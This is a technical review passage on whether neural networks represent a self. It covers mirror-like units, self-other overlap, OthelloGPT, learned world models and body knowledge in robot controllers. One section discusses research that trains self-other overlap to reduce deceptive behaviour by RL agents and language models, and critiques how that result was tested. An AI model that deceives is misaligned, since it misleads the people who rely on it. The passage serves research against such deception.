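Mirror neurons respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. A unit in an artificial network that did the same might represent something common to self and other. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation, looked for such units in very small networks that chose moves for Frog, one of two characters in a simple game. The networks were trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, on about six million game states that a program had labelled with approximately the best action.

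Frog and Toad lose energy on rough ground, and a character in "distress" cannot move forward until it catches a fly or the other character helps it. Wyrick gave each unit a mirror score, the smaller of two increases in its average activity, one when Frog was in distress and one when Toad was. These are the activities of three units in one network:

| | Neither in distress | Frog only | Toad only | Both |
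|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.101 |
| Unit 7 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.129 |
| Unit 9 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| Number of 9s in the players' part of the input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Unit 7's activity rises by 0.051 when Frog is in distress and by 0.036 when Toad is, so its score is 0.036. Unit 9 has a negative score because it responds only to Toad's distress.

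The last row of the table suggests a much simpler explanation than empathy. The input contains a 4 when Frog hops and a 5 when Toad hops, but a 9 when either character is in distress. A unit that merely detects 9s will therefore respond to both characters, and most strongly when both are in distress. Units 3 and 7 behave in roughly this way. The designer had already given Frog's distress and Toad's distress the same code, so the network did not have to learn that they are alike. A better test would use 9 for Frog's distress and 10 for Toad's, and check whether shared units still develop.

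Wyrick argues that uncertainty about which character is which encourages shared representations, and that these could support cooperation. But the average mirror score peaked early in training and then fell as the network's choices improved. The strongest connections from the mirror units led mainly to a unit that favoured "leap", an action that helps Frog itself get past rough ground. One unit that favoured "help" received positive input only from units that responded more to Toad's distress than to Frog's, while another combined the two kinds of input. Wyrick inferred these pathways from connection weights and did not switch off any units, so their effect on behaviour is uncertain. At most, they suggest that helping depended partly on information about which character was in distress.

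### Self-other overlap as a training goal

Some researchers want to increase the similarity between self and other on purpose. Self-other overlap is the degree to which a network responds alike to matching inputs about itself and about another agent. For *n* units, one measure of the difference is

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ (activity on the self input − activity on the other input)²,

where the sum runs over the units and a smaller *d* means more overlap. If three units have activities of 1, 0 and 2 on one input and 1, 1 and 0 on the other, *d* is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.67.

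*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), by researchers at AE Studio, proposes training networks to process information about themselves and others more similarly, in the hope that they will deceive less. The idea draws on neuroscience, including studies that found greater overlap between responses to self and other in the brains of unusually altruistic people. The paper reports less deceptive behaviour after this training in a reinforcement learning task, and fewer deceptive answers from language models.

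Any further training might disrupt a deceptive habit, so a drop in deception would not by itself show that self-other overlap was responsible. One useful control would be to train a network to respond alike to pairs of inputs unrelated to self and other, and see whether deception falls by the same amount.

A more basic objection to overlap is that it removes a distinction agents often need. In the earlier example of two robots on either side of a charger, suppose both now face the charger at (3, 2), with a wall behind A and open floor behind B. If the charger has room for only one robot and A has the emptier battery, A should advance and B should back away. But if training makes the network's activity identical for "I am A" and "I am B" at a layer through which all information must pass, every later layer receives the same input in both cases, and the network must output the same action for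 both robots.

This objection applies only to complete overlap. The network could process "an empty battery is bad" in the same way for both robots while still recording whose battery is empty. A robot needs that record to help its partner, or it may try to recharge itself when its partner's battery is empty. But *d* includes every difference between the two responses, whether it supports deception or ordinary coordination, so researchers would have to choose inputs and layers that leave the useful differences intact, and then test the agent on tasks that require it to tell itself from others.

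### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

A network can distinguish "mine" from "yours" without being either player. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small network of the kind used for language models, to predict the next move in a written record of a game of Othello. In this board game, black and white take turns placing discs. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

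In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) recount that the original researchers could reconstruct the board from the network's activations with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes also worked if they labelled discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Du and colleagues used the labels "empty", "own" and "enemy" for their own version of the network, and their linear probes became more accurate from layer to layer.

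Suppose three neighbouring squares are empty, black and white, in that order. On white's turn, the relative code labels them "empty, yours, mine", and white can legally play on the empty square. If the colours are swapped and it is black's turn, the labels and the legal move are the same. A network with the relative code therefore needs only one rule for both players, instead of the separate rules it would need if it encoded black and white. In the relative code, a black disc that nobody flips still changes from "mine" on black's turn to "yours" on white's.

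OthelloGPT predicts both players' moves rather than playing for one side. It was not trained to win, and Du and colleagues used games made up of random legal moves. The researchers use "mine" to mean "belonging to whoever moves next", so the encoding describes a role in the game, not the network itself. Such an encoding can arise simply because it is an efficient way to apply one rule to both players.

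The same caution applies to agents that act. In the networks that Raileanu and colleagues trained, "self" also means whichever agent the input marks, and the mark moves to the partner when the agent predicts what its partner will do. To distinguish a code for a role, such as the player about to move, from a code for the agent itself, researchers could train a network to play only black while also predicting white's replies. On white's turn, a role code would label the white discs "mine", while a code for the network's own side would still label the black discs "mine".

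## How learned world models separate the agent from its surroundings

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually including the agent's body. Because it predicts the body's movements from the agent's actions, a self-model could easily form inside it. However, the standard designs have no separate component for the agent.

### Practising inside a prediction

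Ha and Schmidhuber set out the modern design in 2018. According to *ARYA* (2026), it had three parts. An autoencoder compressed each observation into a latent state, a short list of numbers from which it could reconstruct the image. A recurrent network predicted the next latent state, and a controller chose the actions. The controller could learn by "dreaming", or practising entirely on the recurrent network's predictions. The later Dreamer agents added a network that predicts reward. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues note in *LeWorldModel* (2026) that agents of this kind need the world model only to train the policy, which then acts without it.

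Kwiatkowski and Lipson's simulated robots also practised inside a learned model, but it predicted only the body's sensor readings, whereas a world model trained on images predicts the whole scene. The latent state for the grid-world robot seen from overhead might include the robot's square, the position of a rolling ball and the picture on a television, with nothing to mark which of these is the agent.

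The distinction is still implicit in the predictions. If a researcher keeps the latent state fixed and changes the action from "stay" to "advance", the robot's predicted position changes, but the predictions for the ball and the television do not. Comparing these predictions reveals the controllable state, the part of the observed world that the agent's actions can change. However, the researcher makes this comparison, and the network may never do anything equivalent.

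### The flickering television

Suppose the television shows one of 16 pictures, chosen at random at every step, which takes 4 bits to encode. The robot can be on any of 25 squares with any of four headings, which makes 100 combinations, or about 6.6 bits. A model that has to reconstruct the whole image must encode both, and if the television fills more of the image than the robot does, a model short of capacity will reduce its error more by encoding the television. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a divided motorway, where an autoencoder produces a different code for every arrangement of cars on the far side, although those cars can't affect the driver.

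An inverse model avoids this by predicting the action taken in a step from the states before and after it. In each of these steps, the robot starts at (2, 2) facing east.

| Robot afterwards | Television | Action |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), facing east | picture 4, then 11 | advance |
| (2, 2), facing north | picture 4, then 7 | turn left and stay |
| (2, 3), facing north | picture 4, then 11 | turn left and advance |
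| (2, 2), facing east | picture 4, then 2 | stay |

The robot's position and heading are enough to identify the action in every row, so a network trained only to predict actions does not need to encode the television column.

This works only if the robot's choices do not depend on the television. If the robot always turned left when picture 4 appeared, the picture would predict the action, and the network would learn to use it.

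A one-step inverse model can also discard too much. On a floor coloured like a chessboard, away from the walls, the colour of the robot's square changes only when the robot advances, and the change in heading shows which way it turned. A code with only eight values (two colours and four headings) is therefore enough to identify every action, but it doesn't record the robot's position.

### Finding the player on the screen

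Researchers had tied representation to control before. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) started from the hypothesis that an agent can control most of the factors that vary in its environment independently of one another. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Choi, Guo and colleagues used action prediction to find the player's character in Atari games, such as the chicken crossing a road full of cars in *Freeway*.

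The network divides the screen into cells. For each cell, it scores the possible actions based on what the cell contains and how that has changed since the previous frame. It also gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and predicts the player's action from the weighted sum of the scores. The cars' movements don't help predict the action, so training shifts the weight towards the chicken, which the player controls. The cell with the largest weight then serves as an estimate of the agent's location.

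Choi and colleagues used this estimate to encourage exploration. The agent earned a bonus of 1/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a location, so the fourth visit was worth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. They compared this agent with a standard agent, an agent whose bonus was based on counting whole screen images, and a control version that used information from the game's internal memory. They averaged the scores over three runs.

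| Game | No bonus | Counting images | Counting learned locations | With game memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 7.2 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 13 | 412 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| *Private Eye* | 574 | 276 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 31 | 204 | 1,100 |

The estimate was useful. It worked as well as the game's own data in two of these games but fell far short in the other two, probably because the network located the character less reliably there. Because the designers built the estimate into the reward, the scores do not show that the policy itself encodes the agent's location.

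Choi and colleagues' network computes each cell's weight from the cell's appearance in the current frame. In the test with two identical robots, it would give both about the same weight, whichever one the agent was controlling. Choi and colleagues describe the result as self-localisation, but the network has learned what the controlled character looks like, which is enough in games where nothing else looks the same. The robot Nico instead classified each moving region by whether its movement matched its motor activity.

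### A guarantee and its conditions

AC-State, the method of Lamb and colleagues, fixes the chessboard problem by using observations several steps apart. It takes the current observation and a later one, and predicts the first action the agent took between them. Suppose the robot starts at (2, 2) facing east. If it is at (5, 2) facing east three steps later, its first action must have been to advance. If it is instead at (2, 3) facing east, it cannot have advanced first. The eight-value code gives the network the same input in both cases, because both end on the other colour with the same heading. To predict correctly, the network has to encode more about position.

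Predicting actions does not by itself force a network to forget the television. AC-State therefore also restricts the code to a limited set of discrete values, which leaves no room for irrelevant detail. Lamb and colleagues prove that the method recovers everything needed to control the agent and nothing else, under these conditions:

- each observation is enough to identify the underlying state;
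- the controllable part of the world responds to actions without randomness;
- the rest of the world changes independently of both the agent's actions and the controllable part;
- the agent can get from any controllable state to any other in a bounded number of steps;
- the data come from varied behaviour that ignores the uncontrollable part.

The first condition rules out the three-by-three view from which the grid-world robot could not tell where it was. The third means that a second robot counts as irrelevant only if it can never get in the first one's way. In experiments, the method located a robot arm despite changing lights and backgrounds, and was also used to explore a maze alongside other agents and to navigate simulated houses.

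AC-State recovers a "control-endogenous" state that covers more than the agent's body. Lamb and colleagues define this state to include an object the arm can move and an obstacle that blocks it. By this definition, the state in the grid world includes both the robot and a crate it can push.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, show the same thing in a simpler setting. They trained a world model to predict its next latent state, which creates a problem of its own. If the network gives every picture the same code, its prediction is always perfect and the code is useless. They therefore minimised

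(error in predicting the next code)² + λ × (error in predicting the action from the two codes)²,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. If the action is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a constant code leaves nothing better than guessing 0, and the squared error of that guess is 1. The network can lower this error only by encoding something about the action's effects. A randomly moving object, on the other hand, makes the next code harder to predict and does not help to identify the action, so both terms favour dropping it.

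The researchers tested this on pictures of moving dots, giving the network a code of 64 numbers and counting how many dimensions it used.

| Scene | Dimensions used |
|---|---|
| Two dots that the agent moves separately | 4 |
| Two dots that always move together | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one that moves at random | 2 |
| Two separate dots, a linked pair and a random dot | 6 |

The count always matched the number of directions the agent could control. In the second scene, one two-dimensional code covers both dots, and it would do the same if one dot were the agent and the other a tool it was holding. A code of this kind would also leave out the base of a robot arm bolted to a bench, because no action moves the base, even though it is part of the robot. These are small artificial scenes, and Ivashkov and colleagues note that the earlier guarantees do not cover their one-step model with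 continuous actions.

### Separate codes by design

Designers can instead tell the network which pixels belong to the robot. *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (2023) gives the robot and its surroundings separate representations. *DEAR* (2024) trains one code using masks that mark the agent's pixels, and pushes a second code to be independent of the first so that the second captures the environment. This separates agent and world clearly, but the network gets the division from the mask rather than discovering it. Requiring independence is also awkward when the agent and environment interact, since the position of a cup in a robot's hand depends on where the hand is.

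The order of training can also help a world model separate the agent from its surroundings. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) starts a simulated robot arm in a scene with no objects, where every change in the picture comes from the arm's own movement, and adds objects later. By then the world model should already predict the arm's motion, so its errors should come mainly from the objects. The paper mainly measures how well a network could reconstruct images, so the results do not show whether the model kept the arm and the objects apart.

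### An almost perfect position probe

LeWorldModel, built by Maes and colleagues, learns from recorded images and actions, without reward, by predicting the code of the next image. It has no inverse model and no mask. A second loss term keeps the codes from becoming constant by pushing them towards a Gaussian distribution that spreads evenly in every direction.

In its simplest test, TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, independently rebuilt the system and trained it four times. A linear probe recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.9977, where 1 would be perfect. This confirms the original finding, a correlation of about 0.996.

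A linear probe's success in reading the dot's position from the codes is weak evidence of a self-model. The Gaussian term requires the codes to differ from picture to picture, and the dot's position is almost the only thing that differs. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, could also do well on the raw picture, without a trained network. Suppose the dot is four pixels of brightness 1, two in column 10 and two in column 11, on a black background. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number, adding the results and dividing by 4 gives 10.5, the centre of the dot. If the dot moves one column to the right, the same calculation gives 11.5.

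Singh's other measurements support the same conclusion. Position was equally readable in a run whose prediction error stopped improving early (0.9977) and in a corrected run whose error fell far lower (0.9971). The action could also be read from two codes a few frames apart (R² = 0.929), but in this world a dot's displacement is proportional to the actions that moved it, so a good code for position already contains that information. A readable position did not guarantee good planning. The original authors' released model reached 84 per cent of goals when each goal came from 25 frames later in a recording, but 8 per cent when the goal was the recording's own target, even though the second test allowed three times as many steps. Each configuration had a single training run.

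In Push-T, an agent pushes a block across a table, so researchers can compare how well a model encodes the agent and another moving object. Maes and colleagues' linear probes recovered the agent's location with a correlation of 0.974 and the block's with 0.986. The model encoded the block at least as clearly as the agent, so a high score for the agent's position is not evidence that the model represents the agent differently from other objects. Changing the action in the model's input would be a better test. Before the agent touches the block, this should change the agent's predicted position but not the block's.

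### A theorem about general agents

All these systems learn a world model because their designers built them to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent trained only to reach goals must also encode a world model if it performs well enough on enough of those goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, *P*(next state | state, action).

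The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. The agent must choose actions without randomness. It must also handle goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, with a success probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its choices then determine every transition probability *P* to within

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

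If *P* is 0.8, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most about 0.06.

In the proof, a researcher recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the floor at (3, 2) is slippery, so "advance" works with probability 0.8. The researcher gives the grid-world robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then advance successfully *at most r* times in ten tries from that square, or turn right first and then succeed *more than r* times. The robot's first turn shows which alternative it chose.

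| *r* | Probability of at most *r* successes | Probability of more than *r* | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | right |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | left |

The robot switches at *r* = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10. More tries make the estimate more precise. An imperfect agent's switching point is less distinct but still present. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

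The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues also state that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Similarly, a probe can show that an agent encodes information without showing that the agent uses it.

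Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state. A capable agent still doesn't have to work out where it is, because the goals in the proof refer to the true state, and the agent can satisfy them without knowing that it has. After its first choice, the robot can wander at random until it has made its ten tries. Cifuentes points out that this holds even if every state looks identical. Such an agent needs to know how likely "advance" is to work at (3, 2), but not that it is at (3, 2). If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

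### Recovering a world model from values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover transitions from an agent's value estimates instead of its choices. Many agents learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. For each goal *g*,

*Q*(state, action, *g*) = Σ *P*(next state | state, action) × *M*(next state, *g*),

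where *M* is the reward on arrival plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Training usually treats *P* as fixed and adjusts *Q*. Letcher and colleagues keep *Q* fixed and search for the *P* that fits it. Suppose "advance" either moves the robot to a square worth 0.9 or leaves it on one worth 0.8, and its Q-value is 0.88. The probability of moving must then be 0.8.

The Q-values for one goal are often not enough to determine which state an action leads to. With a reward only at the charger, being at (4, 5) facing east and being at (5, 4) facing north have the same value, because each is one step away. A second goal at (1, 5) distinguishes them, since it is four steps from the first and five from the second. In a finite world with random transitions, the general result requires at least as many suitable goals as there are states. Without randomness, a single goal is enough for almost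 any choice of rewards, though not for a simple reward at one square.

The method worked with far fewer goals than the theory requires in continuous worlds. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at goals the agent had not been trained on, including reaching particular joint speeds. In a second task, with a car in a valley, the models recovered from an agent trained on positions and another trained on speeds were nearly identical. The results do not cover partially observable worlds, and the extraction procedure needs the reward function and the list of state variables.

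### Does a model of transitions contain a model of the agent?

For the two-jointed arm, the recovered transitions are a forward model of the body, because the state consists of the arm's own joint angles and speeds. More generally, an agent that meets the theorems' conditions encodes what its actions do, which is one of the things a self-model can represent.

It does not follow that the agent represents itself as distinct from the world, because the theorems treat each state as a whole, regardless of how the agent divides it up. The grid-world robot's state could be allocentric ("robot at (3, 2) facing east, charger at (5, 5)") or egocentric ("charger two squares ahead and three to the left", with the distances to the walls). If the states of the two versions correspond one to one, both versions have the same transition probabilities, the same best choices and the same values for those choices.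 Only the allocentric version has an entry for the robot. The egocentric one resembles the desert ant's record of the way to its nest, which Hauser does not count as a self-representation.

The theorems are harder to apply to the case of two identical robots. If the state includes which robot the agent controls, the agent's choices must reflect how that fact changes the effects of its actions, but the researcher has supplied the distinction by including it in the state. If the state leaves it out and the controls can switch without warning, the same state and action lead to different results at different times, which violates the assumption of fixed transition probabilities. To find out which robot it controls, the agent would have to act and watch which one moves, but neither theorem shows that it must learn this.

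## Body knowledge inside controllers trained only to act

A walking robot's reward usually depends on its speed and stability, not on whether it has a self-model like those that engineers built into earlier robots. A controller trained only to act may still learn about its body, much as the blind navigation agents learned to register collisions. Where that knowledge is stored depends on whether the body changes between training episodes. If every episode uses the same body, the network can fit its weights to that body and need not represent leg length or mass as variables. If the body varies, the controller may have to infer which one it has.

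### Why a varying body makes memory useful

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's settings between training episodes. Engineers use it mainly because a controller trained with one fixed set of physical settings often fails on a physical robot, whose weight and friction never quite match the simulation. It also favours controllers that can identify the conditions they are operating under.

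Suppose a drone's thrust is proportional to its throttle. At full throttle, drone A produces twice its own weight in thrust and drone B four times its weight, so A hovers at 50 per cent throttle and B at 25. At a compromise of 37.5 per cent, A accelerates downwards at 0.25 g and B upwards at 0.5 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A controller with memory can do better, because

acceleration ÷ g = (thrust-to-weight ratio × throttle) − 1.

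If the controller tries 30 per cent throttle, drone A accelerates downward at 0.4 g and drone B accelerates upward at 0.2 g, so the controller can tell which drone it is flying from the first change in speed.

Engineers call this online system identification. The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) distinguishes explicit methods, which estimate physical quantities such as mass, from implicit methods, which let the network learn whatever internal representation helps it act.

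### A robot hand and its cube

A well-known implicit case is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an LSTM policy in randomised simulations and then ran it on a physical humanoid hand. In two of ten trials, the hand completed a test sequence as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube.

The researchers trained small nonlinear probes on the policy's memory, each predicting whether one simulator setting was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. Within seconds, the probe for the cube's size was over 80 per cent accurate, but the one for its mass stayed between 50 and 60 per cent. A second policy, which only had to turn a plain block, held more information about mass. The researchers suggest this is because the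 policy tossed the block, so the right amount of force depended more on the block's weight.

The other two probes were for gravity and the length of the simulator's time step. Two of the four settings describe the object the hand was holding and two describe the simulated world, so none describes the hand itself.

Across four block-turning policies, the accuracy with which block size could be read from the policy's memory rose from 68 to 83 per cent as training became more varied. Training time also rose, from 0.64 to 13.8 days over the first three policies, so the added variation may not explain all of the improvement.

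The perturbation tests give more direct evidence about whether the policy uses the information in its memory. In simulated trials of 50 cube flips, the researchers interfered after the 10th flip and again after the 30th. Without interference, the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds from the first flip and settled near 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory, the next flip was slower, and the policy then sped up again. The policy therefore used something in its memory, though the wipe also erased anything stored there about the cube's current motion. Changing the physics without wiping the memory caused more failures than the wipe did, which is consistent with the memory containing estimates that suited the old physics but were wrong for the new.

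One perturbation changed the body by disabling a randomly chosen joint. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The weights were fixed, so this is good evidence that the policy used its memory to adjust to the damaged hand. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have locked in earlier information, or that the policy had had less time to adjust. Their probes covered only the four simulator settings, so the results do not show whether the memory recorded which joint had failed.

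### Reading the body from memory

*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues, 2020) examines knowledge of the body itself in recurrent controllers for the two-legged robot Cassie. The researchers varied 61 properties of the robot between training episodes, such as the mass and damping of its joints. All ten controllers trained this way walked for at least 40 seconds on the physical robot, compared with two of ten trained without the variation.

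Siekmann and colleagues then trained decoders to recover the settings from each controller's memory. For most settings, the decoders did no better on controllers trained with varied bodies than on those trained with one body. The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, where the average error was 1.8 millimetres with varied training and 3.0 without. They had also varied this property the most. They suggest that a single way of walking could tolerate the changes in mass and damping, but not the changes in the pelvis's centre of mass.

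Their comparison is a useful check on the robot hand result, because some of the 80 per cent accuracy for cube size may likewise come from traces of recent inputs that any recurrent network would retain.

*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) provides a real counterpart to the drone example. It used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one small recurrent network to imitate all the teachers. The network did not receive the drones' weights or motor strengths and was not trained to report them. A linear probe on its 16 memory units still recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949. The probe's test set came from the same 1,000 drones, but a weighted sum of 16 numbers could hardly have memorised them. Gravity was constant, so differences in the ratio came only from the drones.

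Part of that score could be reached more simply, because the network received its own previous motor commands as an input. In the simple example above, a drone hovering steadily at 50 per cent throttle must have a ratio of 2. It is easier to show that the network uses information about the drone's body, since the same network flew ten physical drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and no single fixed throttle setting would keep them all in the air.

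*Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a drone controller's internal code shifted abruptly when a 100-gram payload was attached in mid-hover. A conventional controller using physical parameters decoded from that code reproduced the network's motor commands throughout the change. This links the code closely to action, but the study did not test whether editing the code would change the commands accordingly.

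A controller does not need to store a physical property that makes no difference to its choices. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) gave a robot arm a task in which a hidden mass changed the arm's movements but never the correct action. A controller trained to keep its memory small held at most 0.04 bits about the mass while grasping. By comparison, identifying one of four equally likely masses would take 2 bits. The controller still succeeded in 91 to 99 per cent of runs.

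In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one policy on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, without giving it a description of the body. On ten simulated robots it had not been trained on, the policy averaged 0.96 for progress towards a goal, close to the 0.99 of policies trained on each robot. A version that received a description of the body but had a much shorter memory scored 0.78. On physical robots, the policy adapted when the researchers locked a knee or attached stilts.

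The policy's average internal activity was similar for four humanoid robots during the first second, then separated into distinct clusters by the fifth. Liu and colleagues describe the clusters as stable internal models specific to each body. The delay suggests that the policy was accumulating evidence. But different bodies also move differently and send back different joint readings, which would separate the clusters even if the policy did not represent the body. Transplanting the policy's memory from one robot to another, as Wijmans and colleagues did with navigation agents, would help show whether the policy uses that memory to control the robot.

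### A module trained to estimate body and floor

In all these cases, any code for the body arose because it helped the controller act. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) instead trains a separate module to produce an estimate. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed it in two stages for a four-legged robot.

In the first stage, a simulator supplies 17 numbers. Three describe the mass and position of a load, 12 give the strength of the motors, and the last two are the friction and height of the ground. An encoder compresses these into a code *z* of eight numbers, and a policy chooses actions from *z* and the robot's current state. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together. A physical robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so in the second stage an adaptation module learns to estimate *z* from the last half-second of states and actions, minimising

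‖estimated *z* − true *z*‖².

The designers asked for this estimate, so its existence is unsurprising. Its content is more informative because reward determined which information the encoder kept. The researchers compared success rates in simulation.

| Controller | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on varied conditions, with no estimate | 62.4% |
| Module that estimates the 17 numbers directly | 56.5% |
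| RMA with its adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy that receives the true *z* | 76.2% |

Because switching off the module is an intervention, the drop shows that the policy relied on the estimate. Estimating the physical quantities worked much worse than estimating *z*. One reason is that different causes can have the same effect. A 12-kilogram robot with motors at 90 per cent strength accelerates about as fast as a 13.3-kilogram robot with motors at full strength, since 0.9/12 is about 1/13.3. The controller may need only an estimate of how sluggish its legs will be, without separate estimates of mass and motor strength.

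The same ambiguity applies to the body and the floor. Kumar and colleagues had the physical robot cross an oily plastic sheet, which it did in 90 per cent of attempts. In a run that they analysed, two of the eight numbers in *z* changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the surface remained slippery. But they had also wrapped the robot's feet in plastic, so the feet and the floor both contributed to the slipping, and the code could reflect it without distinguishing the two causes. To separate them, an experimenter could change only the feet in some runs and only the floor in others, and check whether different parts of the code respond.

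Some recent designs use both approaches. The controller in *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) has one recurrent network that forms an implicit code and another that explicitly estimates how a load has changed the inertia of the robot's torso.

### Units that persist when the task changes

In 2026, researchers in Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University instead kept the body fixed and changed the task. They assumed that the self is the most persistent part of an agent's experience, so they looked for the part of a controller that changes least as the agent learns new skills.

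The main robot was a simulated quadruped with eight joints. Its policy had two hidden layers of 150 units and no recurrent memory. The robot learned to walk, then to "wiggle" (rotate on the spot), then to "bob" up and down, and repeated this cycle 50 times. Each phase ended when performance levelled off, and the next phase started from the same policy weights with a new reward.

To compare the resulting policies, the researchers fed them all the same recorded observations. Within each hidden layer, they linked any two units whose activity had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and treated each connected set of units as a group. Two units could therefore be in the same group without being directly linked, if other units connected them. The researchers called the largest group the "self" and pooled all the others as the "task" units.

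They next paired each unit in one policy with its closest counterpart in the next. A unit's persistence score averaged two similarities, one between its own activity before and after the switch, and one between its patterns of co-activation with other units. The quantity of interest was

gap = 100 × (mean persistence of "self" units − mean persistence of "task" units).

Across 916 switches in ten training runs, the gap averaged 16.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The researchers calculate a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ but caution that it only describes how consistent the gap was, because switches within a run are not independent. Treating each of the ten runs as one observation is fairer, and the gap is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

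Control policies trained on a single behaviour through the same series of phases showed little or no gap in the first hidden layer and a small one in the second. This result links the gap to changing tasks, but it is a weak test of what the persistent units represent. A policy trained only to walk does not need to reorganise its "task" units, so the gap could be small even if the network encoded its body very well.

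The gap also appeared in a six-legged robot with 18 joints, across six runs, and in a robot arm that learned sets of three to five tasks such as hammering and closing a window. The researchers used a different similarity threshold for each machine, including 0.55 for the six-legged robot and 0.9 for the arm. They showed that the gap stayed positive over a range of thresholds for both legged robots.

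Part of the gap may come from how they measured it. A unit in a large group with similar activity has more potential counterparts in the next policy than a unit in a small group, so it is likely to have a good match even if its role has changed. Comparing "self" and "task" units that have the same number of near-duplicates would remove this advantage.

### Freezing and damaging the persistent units

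The researchers also intervened while the quadruped learned its next behaviour. In one test, they froze the incoming weights of either "self" units or an equal number of "task" units. Over 594 matched pairs of runs, freezing "self" units led to better learning than freezing "task" units, by a median of 1.6 per cent on the study's measure. In the other test, they reset the weights of up to 40 units per layer to new random values. Over 504 matched pairs, resetting "self" units did more harm than resetting "task" units, by a median of 0.6 per cent.

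These effects are small. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the pairs, the advantage kept its direction in 92.7 per cent of the freezing samples and 91.3 per cent of the resetting samples, slightly below conventional standards of confidence. Ranking the runs within each type of switch, which limits the influence of differences in reward scale, raised both figures above 99 per cent. Together, the tests give modest evidence that the persistent units are more worth preserving than the others when the robot learns a new behaviour.

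That would be true of anything the three behaviours share. Besides the robot's body, they shared gravity, the flat floor and its friction, the order of the 48 inputs and the meaning of the eight outputs. Their rewards also overlapped, since all three penalised abrupt or wasteful use of the motors. A group of units that filtered the sensor readings, or kept the robot steady on a flat floor, would persist through every switch and help with the next behaviour, and damaging it would impair performance.

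The network's design makes it even less likely that its activity encoded fixed properties of the body, such as leg length or mass. The network had no memory and only ever controlled one body, so it could work without representing these properties. The persistent units could encode the body's current state, such as its joint angles and speed, but the network received these as inputs.

The Columbia researchers argue that units that work together across all the behaviours cannot be producing the output for just one of them, and are probably coordinating a representation centred on the body. Because these units also matter for learning, the researchers regard them as closer to a description of the agent than to a solution to any task. They see this as a testable notion of self that needs no dedicated module. The argument counts against the units serving only one behaviour, but it does not distinguish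 the body from everything else that stayed the same, such as the floor. Defining the self as whatever persists would therefore include the floor.

### Changing the body while the task stays fixed

A better test would change one thing at a time. After the quadruped has learned its three behaviours, an experimenter could lengthen its legs or redistribute its mass, keep the number of joints and the rewards the same, and let it learn again. In separate runs, the experimenter would change only gravity and friction. Three explanations of the persistent units lead to different predictions for these runs.

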